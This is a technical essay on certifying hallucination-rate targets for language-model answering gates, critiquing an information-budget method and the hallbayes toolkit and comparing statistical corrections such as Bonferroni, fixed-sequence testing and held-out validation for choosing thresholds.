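Suppose a system has exact values for all its probabilities, so neither smoothing nor sampling distorts the budget or the requirement. It answers a question only if the budget is at least the requirement for a 5% target. If every question that passed this test had at least a 95% chance of a right answer, the hallucination rate would be at most 5%, and the operator would need no validation set, error count or δ. Descriptions of the method suggest that passing the test gives this assurance. The introduction to the hallbayes toolkit, reproduced in a forum post titled *Hallucination Risk Calculator & Prompt Re-engineering Toolkit (OpenAI-only)*, offers "a bounded hallucination risk" and a decision to answer or refuse under a service-level target. SourcePulse writes of "transparent mathematical guarantees".

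### From a sufficient budget to an error rate

Write p for the probability of a right answer under the reference. The argument for a certificate would then run as follows, for a question whose average prior q̄ is below 95%:

1. The budget is at least KL(p‖q̄).
2. The requirement is KL(0.95‖q_lo), which is at least KL(0.95‖q̄).
3. The budget is at least the requirement.
4. Therefore p is at least 95%.
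5. Therefore, if the gate answers only such questions, at most 5% of its answers are wrong.

Chlon and colleagues prove the first statement, and the second follows from their definitions. Their algorithm checks the third for each question. They do not prove the fourth, and they describe the requirement more cautiously, as a minimum budget for the target. Without the last two statements, setting a target of 5% does not certify an error rate of at most 5%.

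The design has several strengths. The threshold of 1 comes from the definition of the ratio, and Chlon and colleagues fixed it, along with the cap and the random seeds, before scoring the test questions. It therefore needs no correction for selection, as a threshold tuned on labels would. The requirement uses the ordering under which the model does worst, so one bad ordering can block an answer. The claims are also relative to a named reference, such as a database or a set of unit tests, so anyone who doubts a decision knows what to check. Chlon and colleagues add that any guarantee must allow for errors in the verifier.

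These are good reasons to expect a cautious gate, but they do not put p above 95%.

### A floor under the risk

If every ordering gives a prior of 10%, a budget of 2.0 nats just meets the requirement for a 5% target, and the system answers. The inequality allows any p for which KL(p‖0.10) is at most 2.0, which means any p up to 95.1%. That includes 95%, but also 40%, where the divergence is 0.31, and 10%, where it is zero. The risk, 1 − p, could therefore be anything from 4.9% to 100%.

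A measured budget thus gives an upper bound on p and a lower bound on the risk, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the risk. Meeting the information requirement is necessary for reaching the target but does not guarantee it, so passing the test means only that the inequality has not ruled out the target.

Failing the test would rule out the target if the requirement used the average prior, but it uses the worst-case prior, so a system can fail even when the inequality allows the target. In the earlier example with five orderings at 50% and one at 2%, the system abstained with a budget of 1.23 nats. At the average prior of 42%, a 95% success probability requires only 0.65 nats, about half the budget, so the inequality did not rule out the target. Abstaining may still be wise when the orderings disagree so much, but the theorem does not justify it.

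The cap on the budget has a similar effect. Chlon and colleagues prove that capping large terms can only lower the budget, which makes the gate harder to pass. But a budget that is too low no longer gives a correct ceiling on p. Suppose the reference is a known answer and every ordering gives that answer a probability of 0.01%. The true budget is 9.2 nats, and the cap reduces it to 6. The formula for the largest achievable success probability then gives 72%, although the reference assigns the answer a probability of 100%.

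Both adjustments make the gate stricter in many cases. A stricter gate may well make fewer errors, but counting them requires labelled answers.

### Whose probability is it?

Even a proof that p is at least 95% would not certify an error rate, because p is a probability under the reference, but the user sees the model's answer. In the experiments by Chlon and colleagues, the reference is the known answer, so p is 100% for every question, however badly the model does.

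If the right answer to a question has a probability of 2% under every ordering, the budget is −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats, and the requirement is 3.52 nats. The ratio is 1.11, so the algorithm, as published, answers the question. An answer drawn from the model's probabilities is wrong 98% of the time. If there were 1,000 such questions, all of them would pass the gate and about 980 answers would be wrong. The inequality holds for every one of these questions, since KL(1‖0.02) is also 3.91 nats.

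A large budget means only that the reference and the model disagree. If the reference has information that the model lacks, passing it on might correct the model, and the budget gives the size of that correction. But no step of the published algorithm gives the model this information before it answers, so calculating the budget does not correct the model.

The problem remains with the references meant for deployment. If a database lookup settles a yes/no decision, such as whether to approve a request, the reference probability of "yes" is 1 or 0, and q is the model's probability of "yes". For a drafted program, the reference is 1 if the draft passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails, and q is a second model's estimate of the probability that it will pass. A calibrated probability from a judge can also serve as the reference. The table applies the published formulas to five cases with a 5%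 target, assuming that all orderings give the same q.

| Reference | Reference probability | q | Budget | Requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 100% | 2% | 3.91 | 3.52 | Answer |
| Lookup returns "no" | 0% | 99% | 4.61 | 0.04 | Answer |
| Lookup returns "no" | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 4.18 | Abstain |
| Draft fails its tests | 0% | 90% | 2.30 | 0.02 | Release |
| Judge doubts the draft | 60% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.02 | Release |

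When the lookup returns "no", the rule answers if the model gives "yes" a probability near 1 and abstains if it gives "no" a probability near 1, which is the wrong way round. The rule also releases a draft that fails its tests whenever the second model gave it more than about a 45% chance of passing. An engineer would surely notice this and add a check that withholds failing drafts, but that check alone would make the gate unnecessary, as would showing the user the lookup result.

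The rule gives the right result in one case, when the judge's probability p that a draft is right is higher than q and all the orderings agree. Then KL(p‖q) is at least KL(0.95‖q) exactly when p is at least 95%, so the rule passes only drafts that meet that threshold. If the judge is calibrated, at most about 5% of those drafts will be wrong. Here q doesn't affect the decision, and the operator could just compare p with 95%. The error rate depends on the judge's calibration, which the operator has to measure with labels.

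The hallbayes toolkit uses the same model with the full prompt as its reference, and the forum post confirms that all scoring relies only on OpenAI's chat service. Suppose a retrieved document names the wrong Nobel laureate. The model gives that name with probability 99% when it sees the document and 10% when it does not. The budget of 2.22 nats exceeds the requirement of 1.99, so the system gives the wrong answer. The large budget is useful to the operator because it shows that the model's answer depends on the document, but it is not evidence that the document is correct.

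### Supporting evidence lowers the budget

The experiment with zero to three supportive passages is the best evidence that the budget is related to hallucination. Chlon and colleagues held the total number of passages fixed, so a longer prompt cannot explain the result. Going from zero to three supportive passages lowered the hallucination rate, raised the answer rate by 37.5 percentage points and raised accuracy by 45.6 points. The number of supportive passages had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the budget. In the fitted line, the hallucination rate fell by 12.7 points for each one-nat decrease in the budget, compared with about 11 points in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B.

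The experiment makes a good case that supportive evidence reduces hallucination. But when the reference is a known answer, the budget falls whenever the model gives the right answer a higher probability, so we would expect errors to fall too.

Supportive passages lowered the budget, which is awkward for a rule that allows an answer when the budget is large enough. The requirement also falls as q rises, so the ratio of budget to requirement can still improve, but it need not separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose that three supportive passages raise q from 20% to 62% in every ordering. The budget then falls from 1.61 to 0.48 nats, close to the observed drop of 1.1 nats, and the requirement falls from 1.34 to 0.30 nats. The ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.57. The gate allows an answer with or without the passages, although the model's chance of being right is far below 95% either way.

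Chlon and colleagues interpret the falling budget as support for their theory because, they argue, evidence makes the available information more sufficient. They do not explain how this fits with a ratio in which a larger budget means greater sufficiency.

In an appendix on rare events, the budgets instead rise with the average prior. The last column below gives the budget's possible range if the reference were a known answer and the cap were 6 nats, as in the main experiments. The low end applies when all orderings agree, and the high end when they disagree as much as possible.

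| Average prior | Published budget | Requirement | Decision | Possible with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 0.83 | 5.29 | Refuse | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| 4.2% | 1.91 | 3.78 | Refuse | 3.2 to 5.8 |
| 16.7% | 2.64 | 2.48 | Answer | 1.8 to 5.0 |
| 33.3% | 2.74 | 1.61 | Answer | 1.1 to 4.0 |
| 50.0% | 2.81 | 0.98 | Answer | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| 66.7% | 2.85 | 0.51 | Answer | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| 83.3% | 2.89 | 0.20 | Answer | 0.2 to 1.0 |
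| 100.0% | 2.95 | 0.00 | Answer | 0.0 |

The decisions look sensible, since the system refuses when the right answer is improbable and answers when it is likely. But five of the eight budgets fall outside the possible range. For example, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 100%, the budget should be zero, but the published figure is 2.95. Chlon and colleagues do not explain how they obtained these budgets, so the table cannot count as evidence for the algorithm as they define it, which would answer the 2% question above.

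### The audit of 528 questions

When the toolkit appeared, a commenter in *Hallucination Risk Calculator* (2025), a Hacker News thread, complained that neither the repository nor the paper it linked to showed that the method could predict hallucinations. Chlon and colleagues have since published an audit. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on four collections of questions with evidence, and tested it on 528 held-out questions from those collections and a fifth, whose questions had insufficient or outdated evidence. They used six orderings for each question.

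The gate abstained on 24.1% of the questions. Chlon and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0.0–0.7% and an accuracy of 80.5% on the questions it answered. They also report that 96.2% of the gate's decisions were correct, meaning that it answered when the answer passed the yes/no test and abstained when the answer failed. In other settings, the share of correct decisions was 94.7% with three orderings and 97.1% with twelve, and it ranged from 95.1% to 97.5% as the cap went from 4 to 8 nats.

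This gate appears excellent. If none of the answers given failed the test, the other figures imply that it withheld about 107 answers that would have failed and only about 20 that would have passed.

However, the gate had access to the correct answers. The audit calculated each budget from the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome, and nobody has that probability for a new question from a user. The gate's high agreement with the labels therefore does not predict how it would perform without them. Chlon and colleagues respond to the charge of circularity by arguing that a tautological measure would have agreed with the labels every time, whereas theirs disagreed in 3.8% of cases. This shows that the gate does more than copy the label, but not that it could work without one. Testing that would require replacing the known answer with a reference available in deployment.

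The range of 0.0–0.7% also depends on the denominator. Zero hallucinations among all 528 questions gives a two-sided 95% Wilson interval with an upper limit of 0.7%. But Chlon and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of answered questions, and zero among the roughly 401 answered gives an upper limit of 0.9%. The difference is small here but would be larger for a gate that abstained more often.

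The accuracy figure matters much more. If 80.5% of about 401 answers were correct, about 78 were wrong, yet the reported hallucination rate is close to zero. Chlon and colleagues define an answer as a hallucination if it fails the gate's yes/no test and as inaccurate if it is wrong for the task, and they note that these "need not coincide". They mention factual accuracy, unit tests and compliance with constraints as possible tests, but they do not say which test the roughly 78 wrong answers passed in the audit.

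An operator who promises that at most 5% of answers will be wrong needs a yes/no test that detects wrong answers. When every wrong answer counts as an error, the audit's error rate is 19.5% (78 of 401), and the exact 95% upper limit is about 23%, far above the 5% target. If the promise concerned only the narrower test, and the gate had not used the labels, zero failures in 401 answers would give an exact upper limit of 0.74%, which is low enough to certify a 1% target.

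The audit also covers only one fine-tuned model, Gemma-2-9B, which was trained on four of the five collections that supplied the test questions. The results cannot certify an error rate for GPT-4o or for questions from another source.

### An answer with a printed risk of 0.541

The toolkit's output makes the direction of the inequality easy to miss. When deepset ran it with evidence about the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics, the program printed the decision "ANSWER" beside a "risk bound" of 0.541. If that bound follows from the inequality, it is a lower bound, so the risk is at least 54.1%, more than ten times a 5% target. But GPT-4o's reply was correct and repeated the names in the evidence. When GPT-4o answered the same question from memory, also correctly, the printed risk was 0.000, which as a lower bound is consistent with any risk.

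Under Chlon and colleagues' definitions, a system with a 5% target should never answer with a printed risk above 5%. The risk figure uses the average prior, which cannot be lower than the worst-case prior used in the requirement. A budget large enough for a 95% success probability at the worst-case prior is therefore also large enough at the average prior. The 0.541 probably arose because the program replaced a zero count with two different numbers.

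Correcting the program would remove the contradiction but could make the output more misleading. The program would then print a risk of at most 5% with every decision to answer. Readers would naturally take this as a guarantee about the error rate, but the printed figure would still be the smallest risk that the inequality allows.

The four runs are demonstrations, and deepset does not present them as a measurement of the error rate. All three answers were correct, but a sample of three gives an exact upper limit of 63% on the error rate. deepset did not add the experiment to Haystack's core, and its guide relies on the final release of the archived package, tested only with the version of Haystack current in February 2026. deepset gives no reason for leaving the experiment out, so its omission is not evidence that the method performed badly.

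### Using the ratio as a score

An operator can still use the ratio of budget to requirement as the score in an answering gate, provided the reference is available without labels. The binomial argument works for any score with a threshold fixed in advance. If a gate with a threshold of 1 produced the running case's 12 errors in 400 answers, it would qualify for the certificate at a 5% target, and so would a gate that scored questions by word count and had the same result. A poor score would usually leave more wrong answers among the 400, so the gate would fail certification more often, but the guarantee would not be weaker.

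The operator can choose a threshold of 1 without using any labels, which leaves all of them for counting errors. But the theory doesn't imply that this threshold will produce an error rate near 5%. If the gate makes 40 errors in 400 answers, the operator will have to try a higher threshold, and that choice will depend on the labels.

It is also unclear how well the ratio ranks questions by reliability. Chlon and colleagues do not compare it with simpler scores, such as the probability that the model gives its own answer, averaged across orderings. Both scores need several model calls per question, and the ratio also needs a reference. A useful comparison would apply both to the same labelled questions, without using the labels in either score, and count the wrong answers when the model answers the same share of questions under each.

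## Margins and thresholds chosen on validation data

If a gate makes 40 errors in 400 answers, the operator needs a stricter gate to certify a 5% target, and will probably look for one using the labelled questions they already have. Operators usually add some caution to this search, which they call a margin. The word covers several quantities, and confusing them can make the gate reject good answers unnecessarily or make the certificate's actual confidence lower than its stated confidence. An operator who wrote down the threshold before seeing any labels, as in the running case, makes one test at the full δ, with no correction needed.

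### Three quantities called a margin

The confidence margin is the distance between the observed rate and its upper confidence limit. It allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually few errors. In the running case the observed rate is 3% and the exact limit is 4.82%, so the confidence margin is 1.82 percentage points. The margin follows from the number of answers, the number of errors and δ, so the operator does not set it directly.

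The tuning margin is the difference between the target rate and the lower rate that the operator aims for when setting the gate. For example, an operator with a 5% target who tightens the threshold until the observed rate is 3% has a tuning margin of 2 points. This margin alone does not certify the target, because whether it is large enough depends on the sample size. The exact upper limit is below 5% for 12 errors in 400 answers, but it is 7.6% for 3 errors in 100.

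The score surplus is an extra amount that the gate requires from each answer's score. In deepset's version of the hallbayes toolkit, every run prints a surplus of 0.2 nats although the code never sets one, so 0.2 is evidently the default. The printed name, "extra_bits", suggests that the program adds the surplus to the information requirement, which would raise the requirement from 1.89 to 2.09 nats in those runs.

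The change in target hallucination rate that corresponds to a given surplus in nats depends on the prior. At the prior of 1/9 used in those runs, adding 0.2 nats to the requirement has the same effect as lowering the target from 5% to about 1.4%. At a prior of 50%, it raises the requirement for a 5% target from 0.495 to 0.695 nats, slightly more than a target of zero would require.

### Counting the same caution twice

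The upper confidence limit already allows for chance, so an operator who lowers the target from 5% to 3% for the same reason, and then requires the limit to be at most 3%, allows for it twice. With 400 answers, the exact limit meets the 3% target only if there are at most 6 errors, whereas the 5% target allows 12. A gate with a true rate of 2% would then pass 31% of the time instead of 94%. The probability of certifying a gate with a true rate of 5% would be about 1 in 5,000, although the operator had agreed to accept 1 in 20.

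The two margins can also be equivalent. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* presents its simplest rule this way, using Hoeffding's limit, which adds a fixed amount to the observed rate when the sample size is fixed. For the error rate over all 1,000 questions, that amount is 3.9 points. An operator can compare the limit with 5%, or the observed rate with 1.1%, and reach the same decision. Comparing the limit with 1.1% would apply the 3.9-point margin twice.

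A tuning margin is useful when it serves a different purpose from the confidence limit. An operator might choose a gate with an observed hallucination rate of 3% on one set of labels, then test it against the full 5% target on another. The margin makes the gate more likely to pass the second test but also means it answers fewer questions. The guarantee comes from the confidence limit on the second set.

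The score surplus works similarly. A larger surplus usually removes some wrong answers, and the error count reflects this, so the operator should neither raise the confidence limit to allow for the surplus nor lower it because the gate is already cautious. A lower target can still make sense as protection against something the limit ignores, such as mislabelled answers, but the operator should then say what the lower target protects against.

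### The smallest margin that passes

An intuitive way to set the score surplus is to try several values on the validation set and take the smallest one whose Wilson limit is at most h*. A smaller surplus lets more answers through, so this seems to find the most useful gate that is still safe. The table applies the method to invented results for four values, all tested on the same 1,000 validation questions. The last column gives the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were 5%.

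| Surplus | Answers | Wrong | Observed rate | Wilson limit | Exact limit | Probability at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 89% |
| 0.2 nats | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 0.4 nats | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.75% | 4.82% | 3.6% |
| 0.6 nats | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.05% | 4.16% | 1.3% |

The recipe selects a surplus of 0.4 nats, with 12 errors in 400 answers and a limit of 4.75%, all as in the running case. But the operator tested only one gate in the running case, whereas here the operator tested four and kept one that passed. Testing more gates makes it more likely that a gate that misses the target will pass.

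The size of the problem depends on the true rates of all four gates. Suppose that the score is unrelated to which of these answers are wrong, and that the true rate is just above 5% at every surplus. Each gate, tested alone, would pass the Wilson rule between 3.1% and 5.0% of the time. The recipe issues a certificate if any gate passes, and a direct calculation gives a probability of 8.3% for this, or 7.2% with exact limits. Adding the four separate Wilson probabilities gives an upper bound of 15%. The actual probability is lower because the gates share many answers and so tend to pass together.

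If only one of the four gates misses the target, the recipe makes an error only if it passes that gate, so the risk is no higher than in a single test. An operator can't rely on this, because knowing which gates miss the target would make the test unnecessary.

Trying more thresholds raises the risk of certifying one that misses the target. Suppose an operator ranks 400 answers by score and tests every possible threshold, from strictest to loosest, with exact limits at 95% confidence. If the true hallucination rate is just above a 5% target at every threshold, at least one threshold will still pass about one time in six, more than three times the 5% risk that 95% confidence allows for a single test. A threshold can first pass at 59 answers, if all are correct, and another chance comes each time the limit allows one more error. The risk grows much more slowly than the number of thresholds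 because neighbouring thresholds share nearly all their answers.

The selected gate's observed rate is also likely to understate its true rate. A gate with a true rate of 5% can enter the recipe's shortlist only in samples where it makes unusually few errors, so the winner's rate on new questions is likely to be somewhat higher than the observed 3%.

### Dividing δ among the thresholds

The simplest repair is to make each test harder to pass. If the operator tests K gates and allows each a false-certification risk of δ/K, the risk of falsely certifying any of them is at most δ. This is the union bound, often called the Bonferroni correction. It holds regardless of how much the gates' samples overlap or how the operator chooses among the gates that pass.

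With four gates, each test has a δ of 1.25%. The Wilson limits for the last two rows of the sweep rise to 5.6% and 5.1%, and the exact limits are 5.5% and 5.03%, so neither gate passes. The 250-answer gate fails narrowly because, at a true rate of 5%, the probability of five or fewer errors is 1.31%, just above the 1.25% allowed. If the operator had planned only three gates, each test would have had a δ of 1.67% and this gate would have passed. But the operator cannot drop the 600-answer gate after seeing its poor result, because that would be another choice based on the labels.

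The shares of δ need not be equal. An operator who expected the strict gate to be the most likely to pass could have given it 2% and the others 1% each, and the strict gate would have passed. The operator has to fix the shares before looking at the labels.

With the correction, the number of answers needed grows slowly as the list gets longer. By the KL planning formula, four gates need about 1.5 times as many answers as one, and 100 gates need about 2.5 times as many. That is still considerable extra work when a person has to check each answer.

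Dong and Shinnou use this correction in the main theorem for their answering gate. The operator writes down K candidate thresholds, computes a limit for each with δ/K, and takes the loosest threshold whose limit meets the target. They suggest spacing the thresholds evenly over the score range or setting them from a separate pilot sample. The theorem holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K limits are above the corresponding true rates, in which case every gate that passes, including the chosen one, meets the target.

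*Learn then Test* (2021), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, generalised the idea. For each setting of a system, it calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting misses the target. For a gate with yes/no labels, this can be the exact binomial probability in the last column of the sweep. The hypotheses are then tested together, using any method that limits the chance of even one false rejection among them. Dividing δ is one such method, but it often isn't the best one for a list of thresholds. The operator may use any setting whose hypothesis is rejected, and can choose among these settings by any criterion, such as the highest answer rate.

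### Testing in a fixed order

Thresholds usually have a natural order, because stricter gates tend to make fewer errors. The operator can therefore use fixed-sequence testing, in which they test each gate at the full δ from strictest to loosest, stop at the first failure, and keep the last gate that passed.

In the sweep, the operator tests the 250-answer gate first. Its probability in the last column is 1.3%, which is below 5%, so it passes. The 400-answer gate also passes, at 3.6%. The 500-answer gate fails at 18%, so the operator stops without testing the 600-answer gate. The procedure certifies the 400-answer gate at the full 95% confidence, the same gate that the uncorrected recipe picked.

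Running three tests at 5% carries no more risk of false certification than running one. The true rates and the order of the gates, not the sample, determine which gate is the first that truly misses the target. The procedure must pass this gate before it can certify any later one, and an exact test passes it with probability at most δ. Certifying an earlier gate is not an error, because every earlier gate meets the target. If all four gates in the sweep had a true rate just above 5%, the strictest would pass 3.1% of the time, and that would be the total risk of false certification.

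The guarantee holds for any order fixed without using the labels, even if stricter gates do not have lower error rates. If the order is a bad guess, the procedure may stop early and certify little. In the reverse order, for example, the operator would have tested the 600-answer gate first, failed, and certified nothing.

One failure ends the procedure, even if it happens by chance. If the 250-answer gate had made 7 errors instead of 5, it would have failed, and the operator could not have gone on to test the 400-answer gate. The loss of power is moderate in this example. If the true rates of the 250- and 400-answer gates are 2% and 3%, the 400-answer gate would pass on its own 58% of the time, and both gates would pass 53% of the time. With δ divided by four, the 400-answer gate may make only 10 errors, and its chance of passing falls to 34%.

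A sequence of tests that starts at a gate with fewer than 59 answers always stops immediately, because such a gate cannot pass an exact 5% test at 95% confidence. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines its chosen threshold as the loosest one where the limit is at most the target, both there and at every stricter threshold. Taken literally, no threshold could meet this definition, because the strictest thresholds let through a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the exact limit is 95%. An operator can instead start at the strictest threshold that lets through a useful number of answers, and can safely look at the scores to choose it as long as the labels stay hidden.

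Apart from its starting point, the procedure defined in *COIN* is fixed-sequence testing, and the paper is right that it needs no Bonferroni correction. The guarantee comes from stopping at the first failure. *COIN* instead attributes it to the error rate "typically" rising as the threshold loosens, which explains only why the procedure can usually loosen the threshold considerably before stopping. An earlier version by Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) gives the same definition, but its practical instructions tell the user to select the largest threshold that passes, on the grounds that the error rate is nearly monotone. A reader who implements only those instructions gets the uncorrected recipe.

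Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm has the same gap. Their theorem uses δ/K and a fixed list, but the algorithm tries every score in the calibration set at the full δ. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, justified by near-monotone risk, yet the algorithm keeps going after a failure and returns the loosest threshold that passes anywhere. In the example with a constant true rate just above 5%, the rate is weakly monotone because it never falls as the gate loosens, but a scan over 400 calibration answers still returns a bad threshold about one time in six. Dong and Shinnou do acknowledge that the exact guarantee is cleanest for a list fixed in advance, or with an extra split or correction. Adding a starting point and a stop at the first failure would repair the algorithm without dividing δ.

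Some gates have more than one threshold, and the possible combinations of thresholds have no obvious order. The documentation of MAPIE, a software library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, gives an example in which a language model judges whether answers are hallucinated. The system labels an answer "not hallucinated" if the judge's score is below a lower threshold and "hallucinated" if it is above an upper threshold, and the judge abstains if the score is in between. The aim is to control the precision of both labels while abstaining as rarely as possible.

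With 20 possible values for each threshold, there are 190 pairs in which the lower threshold is below the upper one. Dividing a δ of 5% equally among them raises the number of error-free answers needed to certify a 5% error rate from 59, for a single pair, to 161. The operator can instead choose a path through the pairs in advance, for instance by moving both thresholds towards each other in small steps, and test along it until the first failure. This misses any good pairs off the path.

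### When the error rate is monotone

If the true error rate never rises as the gate gets stricter, the operator can skip some tests. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* proves the basic result for systems that return a set of possible answers, where a larger set is more cautious. The operator picks the least cautious setting such that the upper limit is below the target at that setting and at every more cautious one. Each limit only has to be valid on its own.

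The proof compares the chosen setting with t*, the setting at which the true rate equals the target. If the chosen setting has a true rate above the target, it must be less cautious than t*, because the true rate is monotone. The rule then requires t* to have passed too, so the upper limit at t* was below the true rate there. A valid upper limit falls below the true rate with probability at most δ. Although t* is unknown, it does not depend on the sample, so the proof only needs the limit at t* to hold.

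The paper says that without monotone risk one would need limits that hold for all settings at once, but this rule does not need anything that strict. Suppose the true rate is continuous and meets the target at the cautious setting where testing starts. Let t* be the first setting after that at which the true rate reaches the target. Any setting whose true rate exceeds the target lies beyond t*, and the rule can choose it only if t* also passes, which is the same argument used for fixed-sequence testing. Monotonicity is essential when the operator does not check every more cautious setting.

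The error rate over all questions never rises as the gate gets stricter. In the sweep, the counts of wrong answers are 36, 20, 12 and 5 out of 1,000 questions. If one gate's limit is below the target, the limits of all stricter gates are too, so they need no separate check. The smallest-margin recipe is therefore correct as it stands for this rate, provided that the limits are exact. With a target of 2% of all questions, the exact limits are 2.9% for 20 errors and 1.94% for 12, so the operator can certify the 400-answer gate without any correction.

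The hallucination rate among given answers has no such protection, because a stricter gate may remove only correct answers. In practice the rate often falls as the gate tightens, but this depends on the score, and the operator would have to assume it holds.

Wang and colleagues examine a related failure in their paper on stability-compensated calibration. An earlier method, linear expectation constraints, avoids the changing denominator by adding up points. With a 5% target, each wrong answer adds 0.95, each right answer subtracts 0.05, and an abstention adds nothing. The total is negative exactly when fewer than 5% of the given answers are wrong. The method uses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less.

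In the sweep, the totals from the loosest gate to the strictest are +6, −5, −8 and −7.5, so the method would pick the 500-answer gate. The totals are not monotonic, since they fall and then rise. The method aims for a rate of at most 5% on average over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. Wang and colleagues construct an example with independent questions in which the method fails to meet even this guarantee.

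Their repair starts from an "anchor", a threshold that already meets the target with some room to spare. They certify the anchor on separate data, using KL limits with δ divided among the candidates, and then loosen the gate to admit a limited number of further calibration answers. That number depends on the room to spare multiplied by the answer rate. For an anchor that answers 40% of questions with a true error rate of 2.5%, and a calibration set of 1,000 questions, the less conservative of their two formulas allows at most 7 more answers, from about 400 to about 407. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, so the method seems a poor use of the extra labels for an operator who wants a certificate.

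### Searching by halves

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses binary search to reduce the number of tests for image classifiers. The algorithm sorts the m labelled examples by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If that gate passes, the algorithm tries a looser one halfway to the end of the list, and if it fails, a stricter one. The search takes about log₂ m steps. Each step uses the exact binomial limit, with δ divided by the number of steps rather than the number of possible thresholds. For 1,000 labelled questions there are 10 steps, so a total δ of 5% allows 0.5% for each.

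Only the first threshold the algorithm visits is independent of the labels. Each later one depends on which earlier ones passed, so across different samples the search could visit any of hundreds of thresholds. The published proof adds up the risks of the steps with a union bound, which treats the visited thresholds as the same in every sample, and 10 shares of δ do not obviously cover all the thresholds the search could visit.

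Dividing the 5% error probability by 10 is enough if stricter gates never have higher true hallucination rates. An error-free search would loosen the gate after every threshold that truly meets the target and tighten it after every one that doesn't, so its path depends only on the true rates. The real search can leave this path by failing a good gate, meaning one that meets the target, but it then tests only stricter gates, which are also good. It can therefore return a bad gate only if it passes a bad gate on the error-free path. There are at most 10 of these, each with a 0.5% risk of being passed, so the total risk is at most 5%. The argument fails if stricter gates can have higher true rates, because the search may then pass a bad gate after failing a good one.

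With plenty of labels, correcting for the search raises the limit only slightly. In the paper, the algorithm ran on about 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a δ of 0.1%. For a 1% target, it found a gate that answered 78% of the images with an observed error rate of 0.79% and a limit of 0.99%. A validation set for a language model is often much smaller. In the sweep, a δ of 0.5% would allow 9 errors in 400 answers, and neither the 400-answer gate nor the 250-answer gate would pass. Fixed-sequence testing over a few well-chosen thresholds is better for a set that small, and it doesn't need the monotone assumption.

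### Certifying on fresh labels

The most flexible repair is to pick the gate on one set of labelled questions and certify it on a held-out test set. The operator can pick the gate by any method, including the smallest-margin recipe, a search over hundreds of scores, or a guess after reading the wrong answers. The gate is fixed before the operator opens the test set, so the exact limit applies at the full δ.

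The drawback is that labels used to choose the margin or threshold no longer count towards the certificate. Suppose the operator splits the sweep's 1,000 questions in half and the gate's 400 answers divide evenly, with 6 errors in 200 answers on the test half. The observed rate is still 3%, but the exact limit is 5.8%, so the gate fails. With 200 answers, it passes only if there are at most 4 errors.

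The split can be uneven. Choosing among four thresholds takes less data than certifying one, so an operator might use 300 questions to choose and keep 700 to certify. The table shows the chance that each repair certifies the 400-answer gate when that gate's true hallucination rate is 3%. For the fixed order, it also assumes that the 250-answer gate has a true rate of 2%. For the splits, it assumes that the operator has already picked the 400-answer gate using the other part of the data.

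| Method | Errors allowed | Chance of certifying the gate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold written down in advance | 12 in 400 | 58% |
| Fixed order, strictest first | 12 in 400, after at most 6 in 250 | 53% |
| 700 of the 1,000 questions held out | 7 in 280 | 40% |
| δ divided by four | 10 in 400 | 34% |
| 500 of the 1,000 questions held out | 4 in 200 | 28% |

Testing in a fixed order does best among the repairs here because the sweep has a sensible order and few steps. Splitting the data is more attractive when the operator wants to compare scores, prompts or models, since these have no natural order. The operator can also combine the two methods by using the first part of the data to choose a score and a short list of thresholds, then testing the list in order on the second part.

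New labels avoid the trade-off. They may also take less work than the original ones, because once the gate is fixed, people need to check only the answers it lets through, about 400 for every 1,000 new questions in this example.

If a gate fails and the operator tightens the threshold and retests on the same answers, the test set has influenced the choice of gate. Two tests at the full δ can then carry a risk of up to 10% of certifying a gate that misses the target. An operator who expects to need a second attempt can test each gate at δ/2 from the start. Alternatively, the operator can specify a stricter fallback gate before testing, test it first, and test the preferred gate only if the fallback passes.

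An operator can accept the default surplus of 0.2 nats, like the toolkit's default threshold of 1, without using any labels, which is a modest advantage. In the sweep, the 0.2-nat gate made 20 errors in 500 answers and would have failed. An operator who moves to 0.4 nats because of that result is using the labels to choose the surplus and needs one of the repairs.

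## Tests of certified thresholds on language models

Researchers usually test a calibrated gate by randomly splitting a pool of labelled questions, setting the threshold on one part and counting wrong answers on the other. They repeat this many times, often 100, and report the average test error rate. A certificate applies to a single calibration set, so how often the gate misses its target would be more relevant than the average. The main studies of language models don't report that frequency, but their figures allow rough estimates of it.

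A test error rate above the target does not prove that the true rate is above it, because the test answers are also a sample. If the gate only just passes the exact 95% limit, its error rate on the calibration part is about 1.645 standard errors below the target. When the calibration and test parts contain equally many answers, the difference between their error rates has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the test rate exceeds the target in about 12% of splits even with a valid limit. This falls to about 6% if the test part contains nine times as many answers as the calibration part.

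### The exact limit and Hoeffding's limit

Dong and Shinnou tested both limits on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and TriviaQA, a factual quiz with free-text answers. The score was semantic entropy, which here measures how much ten answers to the same question vary in meaning. They split each dataset in half 100 times and chose the loosest threshold that passed, scanning all the observed scores without the correction that their theorem requires. They do not state δ or the number of calibration questions, but the gaps between the targets and the test error rates on CommonsenseQA fit a δ of 0.05 and roughly 4,500 questions.

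The table gives their CommonsenseQA results for a 5% target. The answer rates and test error rates are averages over the certified splits only.

| Model | Error rate with no gate | Splits certified, exact | Answer rate, exact | Test error, exact | Splits certified, Hoeffding | Answer rate, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 100 | 66.1% | 4.4% | 81 | 44.6% |
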